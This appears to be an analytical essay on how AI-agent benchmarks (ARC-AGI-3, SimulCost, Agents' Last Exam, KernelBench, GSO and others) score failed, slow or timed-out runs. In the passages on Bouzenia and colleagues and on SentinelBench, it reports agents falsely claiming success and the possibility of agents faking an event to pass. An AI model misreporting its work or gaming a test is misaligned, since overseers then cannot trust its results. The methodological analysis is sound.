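Finishing the last level very slowly adds only 1.3 points to the weighted average. But it also raises the cap on the score, so an agent that saved actions on earlier levels gains 11.3 points. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that adopted the rule, explains that unusual efficiency on one level can make up for a slow level but never for an unsolved one.

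The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. The weights reduce the influence of the first levels, which are tutorials that random play sometimes solves. The cap keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the game's score.

To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible because of the squaring. That is right for the level itself, since an agent that went on to finish it would have scored less than (1/5)² = 0.04 instead of zero.

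But stopping the agent also ends the game. Suppose an agent is slow to grasp the rules and takes six times the baseline number of actions on level 2 of five, but matches the baseline on the other levels. It would score (1 + 2/36 + 12) / 15 = 87.0% without the cutoff, but only 1/15, or 6.7%, with it. Han and colleagues found that many games in one of their set-ups ended at the action limit or at a 12-hour time limit. When they raised both limits, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games rose from 47.32 to 51.66. This modest gain is larger than some of the gaps between leading systems.

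### Equal scores from unequal agents

Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions increases the penalty for slowness relative to the penalty for failure. An agent that finishes every level of every game with twice the baseline actions scores 25%. A second agent that finishes a quarter of the games with the baseline number of actions, and no levels in the rest, also scores 25%. If the second agent finished 30% of the games this way, it would score 30% and beat the first. With an unsquared ratio, as in SPL, the first agent would win by 50% to 30%.

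The foundation defends its scoring by saying it wants to measure intelligence, which it defines as efficiency in learning. An agent that wins by trying everything has shown less understanding than one that quickly works out the rules. That is a good reason for the square in a test of learning, but a user who mainly needs the games finished would choose the slower agent.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, separates the points his agent lost on unfinished levels from those it lost to extra actions. The agent finished 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and scored 59.4%. Of the 40.6 points it lost, 9.2 came from levels where it got stuck, 20.1 from later levels that it never reached, and 11.3 from extra actions on levels it finished. Its median action count on finished levels was 0.77 times the human baseline, which makes it look better than people even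 though its overall score makes it look much worse. The two measures differ mainly because unfinished levels account for nearly three-quarters of the lost points.

### The changes of April 2026

The original rule was stricter. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and the level score could not exceed 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on each level and raised the cap to 1.15.

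ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the reason for the new baseline. On at least one level, players had to make a choice before they had enough information, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest route. With such a tight baseline, one unlucky choice could dominate a player's score.

The old cap had a different fault, in that a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. For example, a player who uses half the baseline actions on levels 1 to 4 and 20% more than the baseline on level 5 scores 89.8% under the old cap and 99.8% under the new one.

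ARC Prize reports that the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. At the time, models finished so few levels that the baseline had little effect on their scores. It has a much larger effect when an agent finishes levels slowly. If the second-best player needs 20 actions and the median player 30, the score of an agent that needs 60 rises from 11% to 25%.

The Decoder also pointed out that the launch figures did not measure people and machines on the same scale. The foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best model scored 0.37%. The human figure meant that at least two people had solved each game, and the foundation ensured this by rejecting or reworking any game that fewer had solved. The model's figure measured its efficiency relative to a strong player's.

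momom2 criticized the new baseline in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. momom2 objected that the baseline includes only successful players, and that squaring makes the score informative mainly for agents close to human performance. Using the published charts, momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80%.

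### Players who did not finish

The median for each level includes only the players who completed that level, so people who gave up don't affect it. ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end of the game. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80 and 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

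The foundation sets a separate baseline for each level, so a player who drops out on level 5 still counts toward the baselines for the first four. The effect is therefore strongest on the last levels. In sp80, at least ten players finished level 1, five finished level 4, and two finished level 6, the last. With two finishers, the rule takes the slower one as the baseline. Level 6 has the largest weight, 29% of the game's total, but its baseline comes from the fewest players, who are probably also among the best.

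Counting the people who don't finish a level would change the scores a lot. Suppose 12 people try a level and two finish, in 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 60, so an agent that needs 120 actions scores 25%. If the baseline were instead the median of all 12 players, with the ten who never finish ranked last, the median player would not finish. Any agent that completes the level would then score the maximum of 115%, however many actions it used. The same would happen on the last level of each of the 15 games that most players failed to complete.

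That would be too generous to the agent, because some of those players might have succeeded if they had continued. Their action counts are right-censored, but the Kaplan-Meier method suits them poorly. The paper reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1, although players had at least 20 minutes. Most unsuccessful players therefore stopped well before the time limit, probably because they were stuck or wanted to try another game. Players earned $5 for each game they solved, and some skipped difficult games to attempt more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded sessions with obviously low effort, so its data already omit some players who gave up.

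A simpler solution is to keep the baseline and score people by the same rule as the agents, with zero for unfinished levels. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) did this using the public game logs and estimated that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since its own models had done badly. But the estimate is plausible because most plays end before the last level and about half of the players who finish a level are slower than the baseline.

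GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the foundation's set-up and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings that affect what the model retains. The higher score is far below 100%, but it is about four-fifths of the average tester's estimated score.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 private games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored up to 62.7% with the Standard harness and up to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

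Widely repeated comparisons set the 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This average includes only levels that Astra finished, but few are missing. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels finished, and Astra scored 98.6% at this setting, so it finished at least 98.6% of the levels by weight. The human baseline is much more selective because it excludes players who gave up. If those players would have needed more actions than the ones who finished, Astra's advantage over a typical tester is larger than 51.7%.

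ARC Prize also compared how many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each harness used. The Provider Adapter needed 49% fewer tokens across the 167 pairs of game and effort setting that both harnesses solved. These are about a third of the 480 possible pairs, given 80 public and unpublished games and six effort settings. The pairs that only one harness solved are probably harder, and the saving on those may be different.

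### Why higher scores often cost less

The costs of the Astra runs look odd at first, because the best scores are often among the cheapest.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
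| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Unfinished games are one possible explanation. At its best, Astra finishes a level in about half the baseline number of actions, but a stuck agent can continue to five times the baseline. A failed level can therefore take about ten times as many actions as a completed one, and the foundation pays for the model's output on every action.

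The number of actions a failed run uses also depends on where the agent gets stuck, since later levels tend to be longer. Suppose five levels have baselines of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 actions. An agent that plays them all at the baseline uses 115 actions. One that almost finishes but gets stuck on the last level uses the most, 65 + 250 = 315. The weakest agent, which gets stuck on the first level, uses only 25.

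The Standard harness shows a similar pattern. Across its six runs, ordered by score, the cost rises from $38,166 at 17.5% to $49,791 at 35.2%, then falls steadily to $26,098 at 62.7%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the effort setting also changes how much the model writes before each action.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra finished nearly every level, yet the cost fell with each increase in effort. A few unfinished levels could account for some of this. If 3% of levels took ten times as many actions as the others, they would raise the total number of actions by 27%. But they cannot explain the whole trend. At high effort, Astra scored 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for unfinished levels, and the run still cost $1,485 more than the lower-scoring run at maximum effort. Some of the saving must therefore come from cheaper play on finished levels. Measuring how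 much would require action counts and costs for each game.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a fixed maximum cost per game after Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded the foundation's $10,000 testing limit. This maximum makes failures cheaper, but it can also stop a model with a high cost per action before the model has taken many actions.

ARC Prize compares Astra's cost with what it paid human testers, about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Testers finished only 42% of the public games they attempted, so each finished game cost about $35, including the $5 bonus. Astra's 99.9% run cost $342 per game, roughly ten times as much. The human cost would probably be higher on the unpublished games, which ARC Prize describes as harder.

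### Scores near 100%

By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page does not identify the harness used for each score. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, so its single column appears to mix scores from the two harnesses.

The game score is also capped at 100%, so agents that reach it can still differ in efficiency. Han and colleagues therefore report the total number of actions too. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 5, finished all 25 public games in 7,302 actions, against 17,135 for the human baseline. This comparison is valid because the agent finished every game. In the foundation's own set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol used 10,619 actions on the same games, 38% fewer than the human baseline, but scored only 13.33%.

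## SimulCost and Agents' Last Exam: failed and timed-out runs of language-model agents

ARC-AGI-3 scores an unfinished level as zero and includes it in the average. SimulCost, a benchmark in which language models choose settings for physics simulations, also gives failures an efficiency of zero but excludes them from its averages.

A simulation becomes more accurate, and more expensive, as its grid gets finer or its time steps get shorter. Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *SimulCost*, asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to find settings that were accurate enough at the lowest cost, which they measured in the simulator's arithmetic operations. In the single-round mode, a model gets one guess. In the multi-round mode, it gets up to ten trials and sees the result of each. Its efficiency on task i is

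Eᵢ = (reference cost / model's cost) × Sᵢ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if the result is accurate enough and 0 if it is not. The reference cost comes from a simple program that scans through possible settings. For a single guess it is the cost of the cheapest adequate setting the scan found, and for several trials it is the cost of the whole scan.

### Why the zeros disappear

Cao and colleagues average these ratios with a *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of n numbers. This is common for ratios. If a model's cost is twice the reference on one task and half on another, its efficiencies are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which suggests a saving, while their geometric mean is 1, the same as the reference.

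But a single zero makes the whole product zero, so a model that failed one task in a thousand would score the same as one that failed them all. Cao and colleagues therefore take the mean over successful tasks only.

Suppose one model completes 2 of 10 tasks with an efficiency of 0.9 on each, and another completes 9 of 10 with an efficiency of 0.6 on each. If we average over completed tasks only, the first model scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6. If we average over all ten tasks and count failures as zeros, the second scores higher, 0.54 to 0.18.

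Another way to include failures is to keep the geometric mean and give each failure a small positive efficiency. A value of 0.01 treats a failure as one-hundredth as efficient as the reference and gives the two models means of 0.02 and 0.40. On a logarithmic scale, each failure adds a fixed penalty, as in the logarithmic rule that SAT solvers' developers considered in 2009. Somebody again has to choose the penalty, but the choice hardly matters in this example because the second model leads for any value below 0.53.

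SimulCost reports success rates next to efficiencies, so readers can look for such reversals. The last column below multiplies the two, as a rough substitute for an average that counts failed runs as zero. All figures are for single guesses.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Efficiency on successes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow, high accuracy | Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| | GPT-5 | 53.9% | 0.80 | 0.43 |
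| Average of all 11 main simulators | GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| | GPT-5 | 61.5% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Heat flow, low accuracy | Qwen3-32B | 34.6% | 19.23 | 6.65 |
| | GPT-5 | 65.2% | 1.96 | 1.28 |

GPT-5 has the lower efficiency but the higher product in the first two comparisons. In the third, Qwen3-32B has the higher product even though it fails about two-thirds of the tasks. An efficiency of 19 means that the model's setting used a nineteenth of the computation that the reference did, which is possible because the scan tries only a limited number of settings. If the ratio has no cap, a few very efficient runs can outweigh many failures. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this by capping each level's score at 115%.

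A cautious strategy can also lower efficiency. A model that always picks a very fine grid will usually be accurate enough but will waste computation. Cao and colleagues found this pattern when they read the models' logs. On Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, Llama-3-70B had the highest success rate with a single guess (46.9%) and the lowest efficiency (0.50), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 30.9% of tasks with an efficiency of 1.02. Llama may have completed harder tasks, or it may have used more computation on the same ones. Comparing the two models on tasks that both solved would help to separate these explanations.

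### Cheap failures and expensive ones

As a check, Cao and colleagues also report each model's cost over all tasks, failures included, relative to the reference.

| Model | Single guess: success rate | Single guess: efficiency on successes | Single guess: relative cost, all tasks | Several trials: success rate | Several trials: efficiency on successes | Several trials: relative cost, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
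| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 0.39 | 1.17 | 80.8% | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.7% | 0.38 | 0.72 | 66.1% | 0.37 | 2.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.5% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 77.1% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 0.39 | 0.57 | 67.7% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.8% | 0.20 | 1.11 | 70.6% | 0.43 | 2.89 |

When models get a single guess, GPT-5 has the highest success rate, but it falls from joint second to last in efficiency once failed runs are included. Some other models use little compute when they fail, because a grid that is too coarse makes a simulation both faster to run and inaccurate. Counting the compute used in failed runs without crediting successes therefore makes less reliable models look more efficient.

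Cao and colleagues conclude that the rankings are consistent because the rank correlation between efficiency and low cost is 0.70 for single guesses and 0.80 for several trials. With only five models, the correlation can be 0.70 even if one model drops to the bottom from one ranking to the other.

When several trials are allowed, SimulCost attributes the costs above 1 to failed runs that keep adding cost until the tenth trial. The table only partly supports this explanation. GPT-5's efficiency of 0.66 on successes corresponds to a cost of 1.52 times the reference, but its cost over all tasks is only 1.18. Every other model except Llama also has a lower cost over all tasks than on successes. Unless the two columns average the costs differently, many failures must have had low costs in this mode too.

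This also affects the benchmark's practical advice. Cao and colleagues warn that trial and error by a language model costs 1.5 to 2.7 times as much as a plain scan, but that range comes only from successful runs. Over all tasks, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B cost slightly less than the scan but left 23% and 32% of the tasks unsolved.

### Grading what exists after five hours

Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) does not need to drop timed-out runs because it can grade unfinished work. Its tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed, such as extracting figures from company filings or programming a milling machine. If an agent is still running after five hours, the software stops it and grades whatever files are in the output folder from 0 to 100.

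The limit stopped 3.8% of runs, which scored 20.7 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. Sun and colleagues also give the figures for three tiers of difficulty, from tasks that agents can already partly do to the hardest ones.

| Tier | Runs stopped | Mean score, stopped runs | Mean score, other runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 3.1% | 39.2 | 48.6 | 9.4 |
| Full-Spectrum | 3.2% | 17.7 | 25.9 | 8.2 |
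| Last-Exam | 6.4% | 1.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| All | 3.8% | 20.7 | 33.2 | 12.5 |

The overall gap is larger than the gap in any tier because the hardest tier has more than its share of the timeouts. If runs were spread across the tiers in proportion to the number of tasks in each, the hardest tier had 24% of the runs and about 39% of the timeouts. If both groups had the same mix of tiers, the gap would be about 8 points instead of 12.5. Some of those 8 points probably also reflect difficulty, since the tasks within a tier are not equally hard.

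The gap therefore does not show how much the limit hurt the agents' results. Measuring that would require letting the stopped runs continue, as Han and colleagues did for ARC-AGI-3 when they raised its limits. The other runs are a poor substitute because they involve different tasks and agents. A stopped agent might have been minutes from finishing or stuck since the first hour, and it might even have spoiled a good file if it had continued.

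However, the possible effect on the overall mean score is small. If every stopped run had earned full marks, the mean would have risen by 0.038 × (100 − 20.7) = 3.0 points. If the stopped runs had scored like the others, it would have risen by 0.5 points. But the order at the top could still change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 24.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5, and ALE-Claw, a simpler agent program that Sun and colleagues wrote, passed 23.0% with the same model. Across all models, the limit stopped 2.0% of Codex's runs and 1.2% of ALE-Claw's.

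A score at the time limit measures how useful the files are to someone who has to collect them after five hours, which is reasonable to measure but differs from progress. In many tasks, the grader awards no points unless a precondition is met. In the milling task, for example, a tool path that would make the machine collide with something scores zero, however close the finished shape would be to the target. A missing file also scores zero. An agent that saves a rough version early and improves it can therefore earn points that an equally advanced agent loses by leaving the export to the end.

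Differences between the agent programs may partly reflect such habits. Codex's stopped runs averaged 35.1 points, almost as many as its other runs (36.8). The stopped runs of Droid, another coding agent, averaged 3.0, against 45.9 for the rest, but the limit stopped only 0.6% of Droid's runs, so the 3.0 average comes from very few cases. The programs also ran with different models. OpenClaw had the highest timeout rate, 5.7%, but Sun and colleagues also used it to test a dozen or so models, including several weak ones.

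Sun and colleagues attribute timeouts to constraints of the environment rather than errors in reasoning, so they leave them out of their breakdown of why agents fail. That attribution is debatable, since all agents had the same five hours and most runs finished in that time. An agent that spends the time on a hopeless approach has also made a mistake, even if the run ends in a timeout.

### Averages over all runs

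Agents' Last Exam reports total time and cost over all tasks, whether or not the agent passed them. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 and Codex with the older GPT-5.4 both took about 52 hours in total, but ALE-Claw passed 23.0% of tasks and Codex passed 7.2%. The totals alone don't show whether Codex worked more slowly or gave up sooner.

An average over all runs combines three quantities. If p is the success rate, s the average length of a successful run and f the average length of a failed one,

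average over all runs = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

When failed runs are shorter than successful ones, an agent can lower its average run length by failing more often. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several older benchmarks with one shared agent program and averaged steps, tokens and time over all tasks of each kind. Their results for two early models show how much the meaning of such an average can vary.

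| Task | Model | Success rate | Steps | Input tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital card game | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 26.9% | 27.0 | 182,300 | 42.4 |
| | Llama-2-70B | 0.6% | 5.1 | 13,700 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge graph | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.0% | 8.3 | 25,400 | 14.7 |
| | Llama-2-70B | 2.0% | 13.9 | 64,500 | 34.6 |
| Web shopping | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.5% | 4.2 | 8,500 | 5.9 |
| | Llama-2-70B | 54.9% | 21.0 | 131,800 | 47.5 |

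Llama-2-70B looks five times as efficient as GPT-3.5-Turbo in the card game, but it almost never wins, so 5.1 steps is in effect the length of a failed run. It also fails almost every time on the knowledge-graph questions, but takes 13.9 steps. Only the web-shopping figures are very informative about efficiency, because the two models' success rates there are nearly equal. Zhu and colleagues likewise use efficiency to distinguish models with similar success rates. Even with similar rates, the two models may have succeeded on different tasks.

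*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) provides a smaller example. Agents must install a program-analysis tool, such as a bug finder, and run it on an open-source project. When the paper's own agent reports that it has finished, a judge checks the evidence, and the agent must continue if the check fails. The judge is the same language model with a separate prompt and no access to the agent's reasoning. Removing the judge lowered the average cost per task from $0.34 to $0.31 because the agent could stop too early. The success rate also fell, from 89% to 69%, so the cost per success rose from about $0.38 to $0.45. These figures come from a single run of each version on 35 tasks.

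Spending limits also distort the average cost by cutting failed runs short. Suppose every success costs $1 and every failure would cost $6 if the agent ran until it gave up. An agent that completes nine of ten tasks would average $1.50 per task, and one that completes five would average $3.50. If the evaluator stops each run at $2, the averages fall to $1.10 and $1.50, and the difference shrinks from $2.00 to $0.40.

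The capped figures are restricted means in dollars instead of minutes. They underestimate the cost for a user who lets the agent run past the cap, and the error is larger for an agent that fails more often.

### Whether failed runs are longer

Bouzenia and colleagues also compared the resources used by failed and successful runs. They tested four agent programs with four models each, and they stopped a run and counted it as a failure once it reached 120 cycles of action and response, $2 of spending or five hours. Failed runs used 2.77 times as many cycles as successful runs, took 4.07 times as long and cost 1.27 times as much. The stopped runs would have used more without these limits.

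The increase in cost is much smaller than the increase in cycles, probably because the runs come from different models. GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token and the lowest success rates, so many of the failed runs cost little per cycle. Failed runs took 3.3 times as many cycles as successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.0 times as many for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Difficulty explains some of the difference in length. Only 15 of the 35 tasks were on Java programs, but they accounted for 62% of failures and took longer in general. With GPT-5-nano, the researchers' own agent averaged 189 minutes on Java tasks and 110 on tasks in C or C++. The ratio of 2.77 therefore compares failures on mostly hard tasks with successes on mostly easier ones. Comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task would be more informative, and should be possible because the researchers ran every configuration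 three times.

The result also depends on who decides whether a run has failed. The agent program Mini-SWE-Agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, reported success on every task, but a manual check confirmed success on only 57%. Agents often stopped once the analysis tool had started or had processed a toy example. An evaluator who trusted the agents' reports would count these short failures as successes, which would make successful runs look shorter and failed runs look longer.

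Failed runs can be shorter or longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the task. GPT-5.4's failed runs on ClawBench were typically less than half as long as its successful ones, while GLM-5's usually lasted until the limit. Llama-2-70B failed quickly at one task and slowly at another. Evaluators who want to estimate how long failures take therefore have to measure this for each combination of agent and task, and should report the average length of failed and successful runs separately.

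On some tasks, an agent should keep running until the limit. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that watch a website and react when something happens, such as a share price reaching $500. In 20 of its 100 tasks the event never occurs, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when the simulation ends. The benchmark includes these tasks because an agent could otherwise pass many of the others by waiting until just before the end and then announcing that the event had happened. An evaluator who treated every run that reached the limit as a timeout would count these successes as unfinished.

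Cost in SentinelBench depends mainly on how the agent waits. On 40-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 cost $4.65 with a tool that only let it pause for a fixed time before checking again, and $0.48 with a tool that woke it when the page changed. The cheaper version also completed more tasks (69% compared with 56%), so its lower cost was not a result of abandoning tasks.

### Predicting how long a success will take

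*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* presents PROBE, a method that predicts before each task an upper limit on how long an agent will need. For example, it might predict that a coding agent will fix a particular bug within 20 interactions. The user chooses how often the predictions should hold, such as 90% of the time. PROBE learns from runs that may have stopped early.

The method also has a budget, an average number of interactions per task that it may spend on checking its predictions. For each new task it does the following:

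1. A model trained on earlier runs proposes an upper bound on the number of interactions.
2. The method chooses a probability of checking the bound. It picks the value that it expects to bring future bounds closest to the target without exceeding the budget.
3. It draws a random number and either runs the task up to the bound or does not run it at all.
4. It makes later bounds looser if the bound was too low, and tighter if it held. If it skipped the task, it adjusts them by the model's own estimate of the chance of a miss.

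Skipping tasks at random avoids the bias that arises when an operator stops the runs that look stuck, but each observed miss must then also represent similar misses among the skipped tasks. If the method checks a bound with probability 0.25 and finds it too low, the miss counts as 1/0.25 = 4. This gives the right miss rate on average, but the feedback jumps between 0 and 4.

PROBE steadies the feedback with the model's estimate. If the model puts the chance of a miss at 0.1, a skipped task counts as 0.1. A checked task counts as 0.1 × (1 − 4) = −0.3 if the bound held and as 4 − 0.3 = 3.7 if it did not. If the true chance of a miss is 0.2, the average feedback is

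0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 3.7) = 0.2.

The feedback is therefore correct on average even though the model's estimate was wrong by half. A good estimate only makes it less noisy.

The paper proves that the bounds hold at the chosen rate, minus a shortfall that can be calculated from the record. Part of the shortfall allows for chance. With 95% confidence and a checking probability that may fall as low as 0.1, this part is 25 percentage points for 1,000 tasks and about 2.5 for 100,000. For a short series of tasks, the proof therefore guarantees much less than the 90% the user asked for.

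The method did better than this in experiments. The paper tests it on agents that fix software issues, search for medical documents and follow instructions. The target was for the bounds to hold 90% of the time, and they held at close to that rate. Uncorrected predictions were too low too often, and a simpler correction that used only the weighting by 1/0.25 and so on gave bounds looser than necessary.

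The promised rate is an average over the whole series of tasks. If the bounds hold for 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, and nine tasks in ten are easy, the overall rate is 90%. For a user whose tasks are all hard, the bounds would be wrong 55% of the time. The method also needs a trustworthy test of success, and the agents' own reports in Bouzenia and colleagues' study were not trustworthy.

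Tasks that the agent can never complete set a stricter limit. The paper gives them an infinite time-to-success, as PhAIL does with dropped items, so no finite bound can hold for them. If an agent cannot complete 30% of its tasks, finite bounds can hold for at most 70%, however well the method works. This problem did not arise in the test on software issues, because the outcome was the number of interactions logged in each run. Those bounds therefore describe how long the agent worked, not necessarily how long it needed to succeed.

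## Code-optimisation benchmarks: average speedup when some programs are wrong

Code-optimisation benchmarks ask an agent to make existing code faster without changing what it computes. They measure the *speedup*, which is the old running time divided by the new one, so a program that used to take 60 seconds and now takes 20 has a speedup of 3. Agents' Last Exam gives partial marks for unfinished files, but a speedup is meaningful only if the new program does the same job as the old one. A sorting program could finish a thousand times sooner by returning its input unsorted.

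A wrong program is a terminal failure. Unlike a timeout, it has a measured running time, often a very short one, which an evaluator can easily include in the average by mistake.

### Three means of the same speedups

Suppose a cautious agent correctly doubles the speed of four programs. A bold agent makes the first program 10 times as fast and the second 3 times as fast, but breaks the other two. The cautious agent's mean speedup is 2 under any kind of mean. The bold agent's mean speedup depends on the kind of mean and on how the two broken programs are counted.

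| Broken programs | Bold agent, arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6.50 | 5.48 | 4.62 |
| Count as 1 (no improvement) | 3.75 | 2.34 | 1.64 |
| Count as 0 | 3.25 | 0 | 0 |

The *harmonic mean* is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so it approaches zero when any value does. The bold agent beats the cautious one in six of the nine cells and loses in three. When broken programs are counted as 1, changing only the type of mean reverses the ranking.

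The harmonic mean gives the speedup in total running time for a user who needs all four jobs done. If each old program took 60 seconds and the user keeps the old version of the broken ones, the bold agent's set takes 6 + 20 + 60 + 60 = 146 seconds. The old set took 240 seconds, so the speedup is 240 / 146 = 1.64. The cautious agent's set takes 120 seconds, a speedup of 2. The arithmetic mean suits a user who runs each program for a fixed hour and wants as much output as possible. In those four hours, the bold agent's set does work that would have taken the old programs 15 hours, and the cautious agent's set does 8 hours' worth. The geometric mean, which SimulCost uses for its efficiency ratios, measures neither total running time nor total output.

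### KernelBench's threshold

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, avoid averaging speedups. Their 250 tasks each ask a language model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code by writing *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics chip. Some models might write a few correct kernels that are very fast, and others many correct kernels that are slow. To rank both kinds on one scale, the benchmark reports

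fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program whose speedup exceeds p) / N,

where N is the number of all tasks. A wrong program counts as a miss however fast it runs, and a model cannot gain by skipping hard tasks. One spectacular kernel adds no more than any other success. At p = 0 the measure is simply the share of correct programs.

The choice of p can still decide the ranking. At p = 1, the cautious agent scores 100% and the bold one 50%. At p = 2, the cautious agent drops to 0% because none of its speedups exceed 2, while the bold one stays at 50%. Plotting fast_p for every p avoids having to choose one. The area under the plot equals the arithmetic mean speedup with wrong programs counted as 0, which is 3.25 for the bold agent. *HPC-Bench* (2026), on scientific computing, directly assigns wrong programs a speedup of 0.

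Timing noise is another reason to choose p with care. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), on physics simulations, sets p to 1.05 instead of 1 because measurement error alone can produce a speedup just above 1. *D2K-Bench* (2026) reports fast_p at 1, 1.5 and 2, and adds an average speedup only for models that got all 26 tasks right. Those averages all cover the same tasks, but a model with 25 correct programs gets no average.

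### GSO and FormulaCode

GSO also counts successes, but its threshold is an expert's work. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, took 102 tasks from 10 codebases in which a developer had made a substantial optimisation. They time the agent's *patch*, its set of edits, against the developer's on n tests:

S = n / sum of (agent's time on test i / expert's time on test i).

The agent succeeds if the patch applies cleanly, passes every correctness check and has an S of at least 0.95. Anything else scores zero. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds.

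S is a harmonic mean because agents sometimes speed up one test enormously and slow down another. If one test takes ten times as long and another runs 1,000 times faster, their speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 have a geometric mean of 10 but a harmonic mean of 0.2.

The rule does not distinguish a wrong patch from a correct one that is too slow. In the 2025 tests, Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for 70% of tasks and o4-mini for 45%, yet both scored below 5% on Opt@1. Most of Claude's failures were therefore working programs, and some may have been useful to the code's owner.

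In the newest scores on Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, Claude Opus 4.7 is first with 44.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting (42.4%) and GPT-5.5 (40.2%). Some of these percentages seem to leave out tasks with no recorded result. The page lists GPT-5.2 at 32.2%, which matches 28 successes in 87 tasks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its official score as 27.45%, or 28 of 102. The official figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 41.2%, so the order of the top three stays the same.

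*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for any speedup. It contains 957 tasks from 70 scientific codebases, with an average of 265 timed workloads per task. If the agent's code fails the correctness tests for a workload, the speedup for that workload is set to 1, as if the agent had made no edits. The overall speedup is the geometric mean over the workloads.

The ranking uses a different measure, the *advantage*, which is the agent's speedup minus the expert's. Sehgal and colleagues describe the overall advantage as a geometric mean of these differences, but that can't be literally right, since the differences can be negative and a geometric mean is undefined for negative numbers. For groups of workloads, they take the geometric mean of the agent's speedups and that of the expert's, then subtract the second from the first.

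Sehgal and colleagues tested seven combinations of agent program and 2025 model on a subset of 108 tasks. OpenHands with Claude 4.0 Sonnet ranked first by advantage, at −0.0112, but sixth by speedup, at 1.054. Terminus 2 with the same model had the highest speedup, 1.099, but ranked fourth by advantage. They explain that large gains on a few easy tasks raise the speedup, whereas the advantage compares the gain on each task with the expert's gain on that task. An agent that did nothing or broke every program would have a speedup of exactly 1, and the experts' speedup was 1.104, so all seven agents' speedups lie in the narrow range between those two values.

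### SWE-fficiency's failed patches

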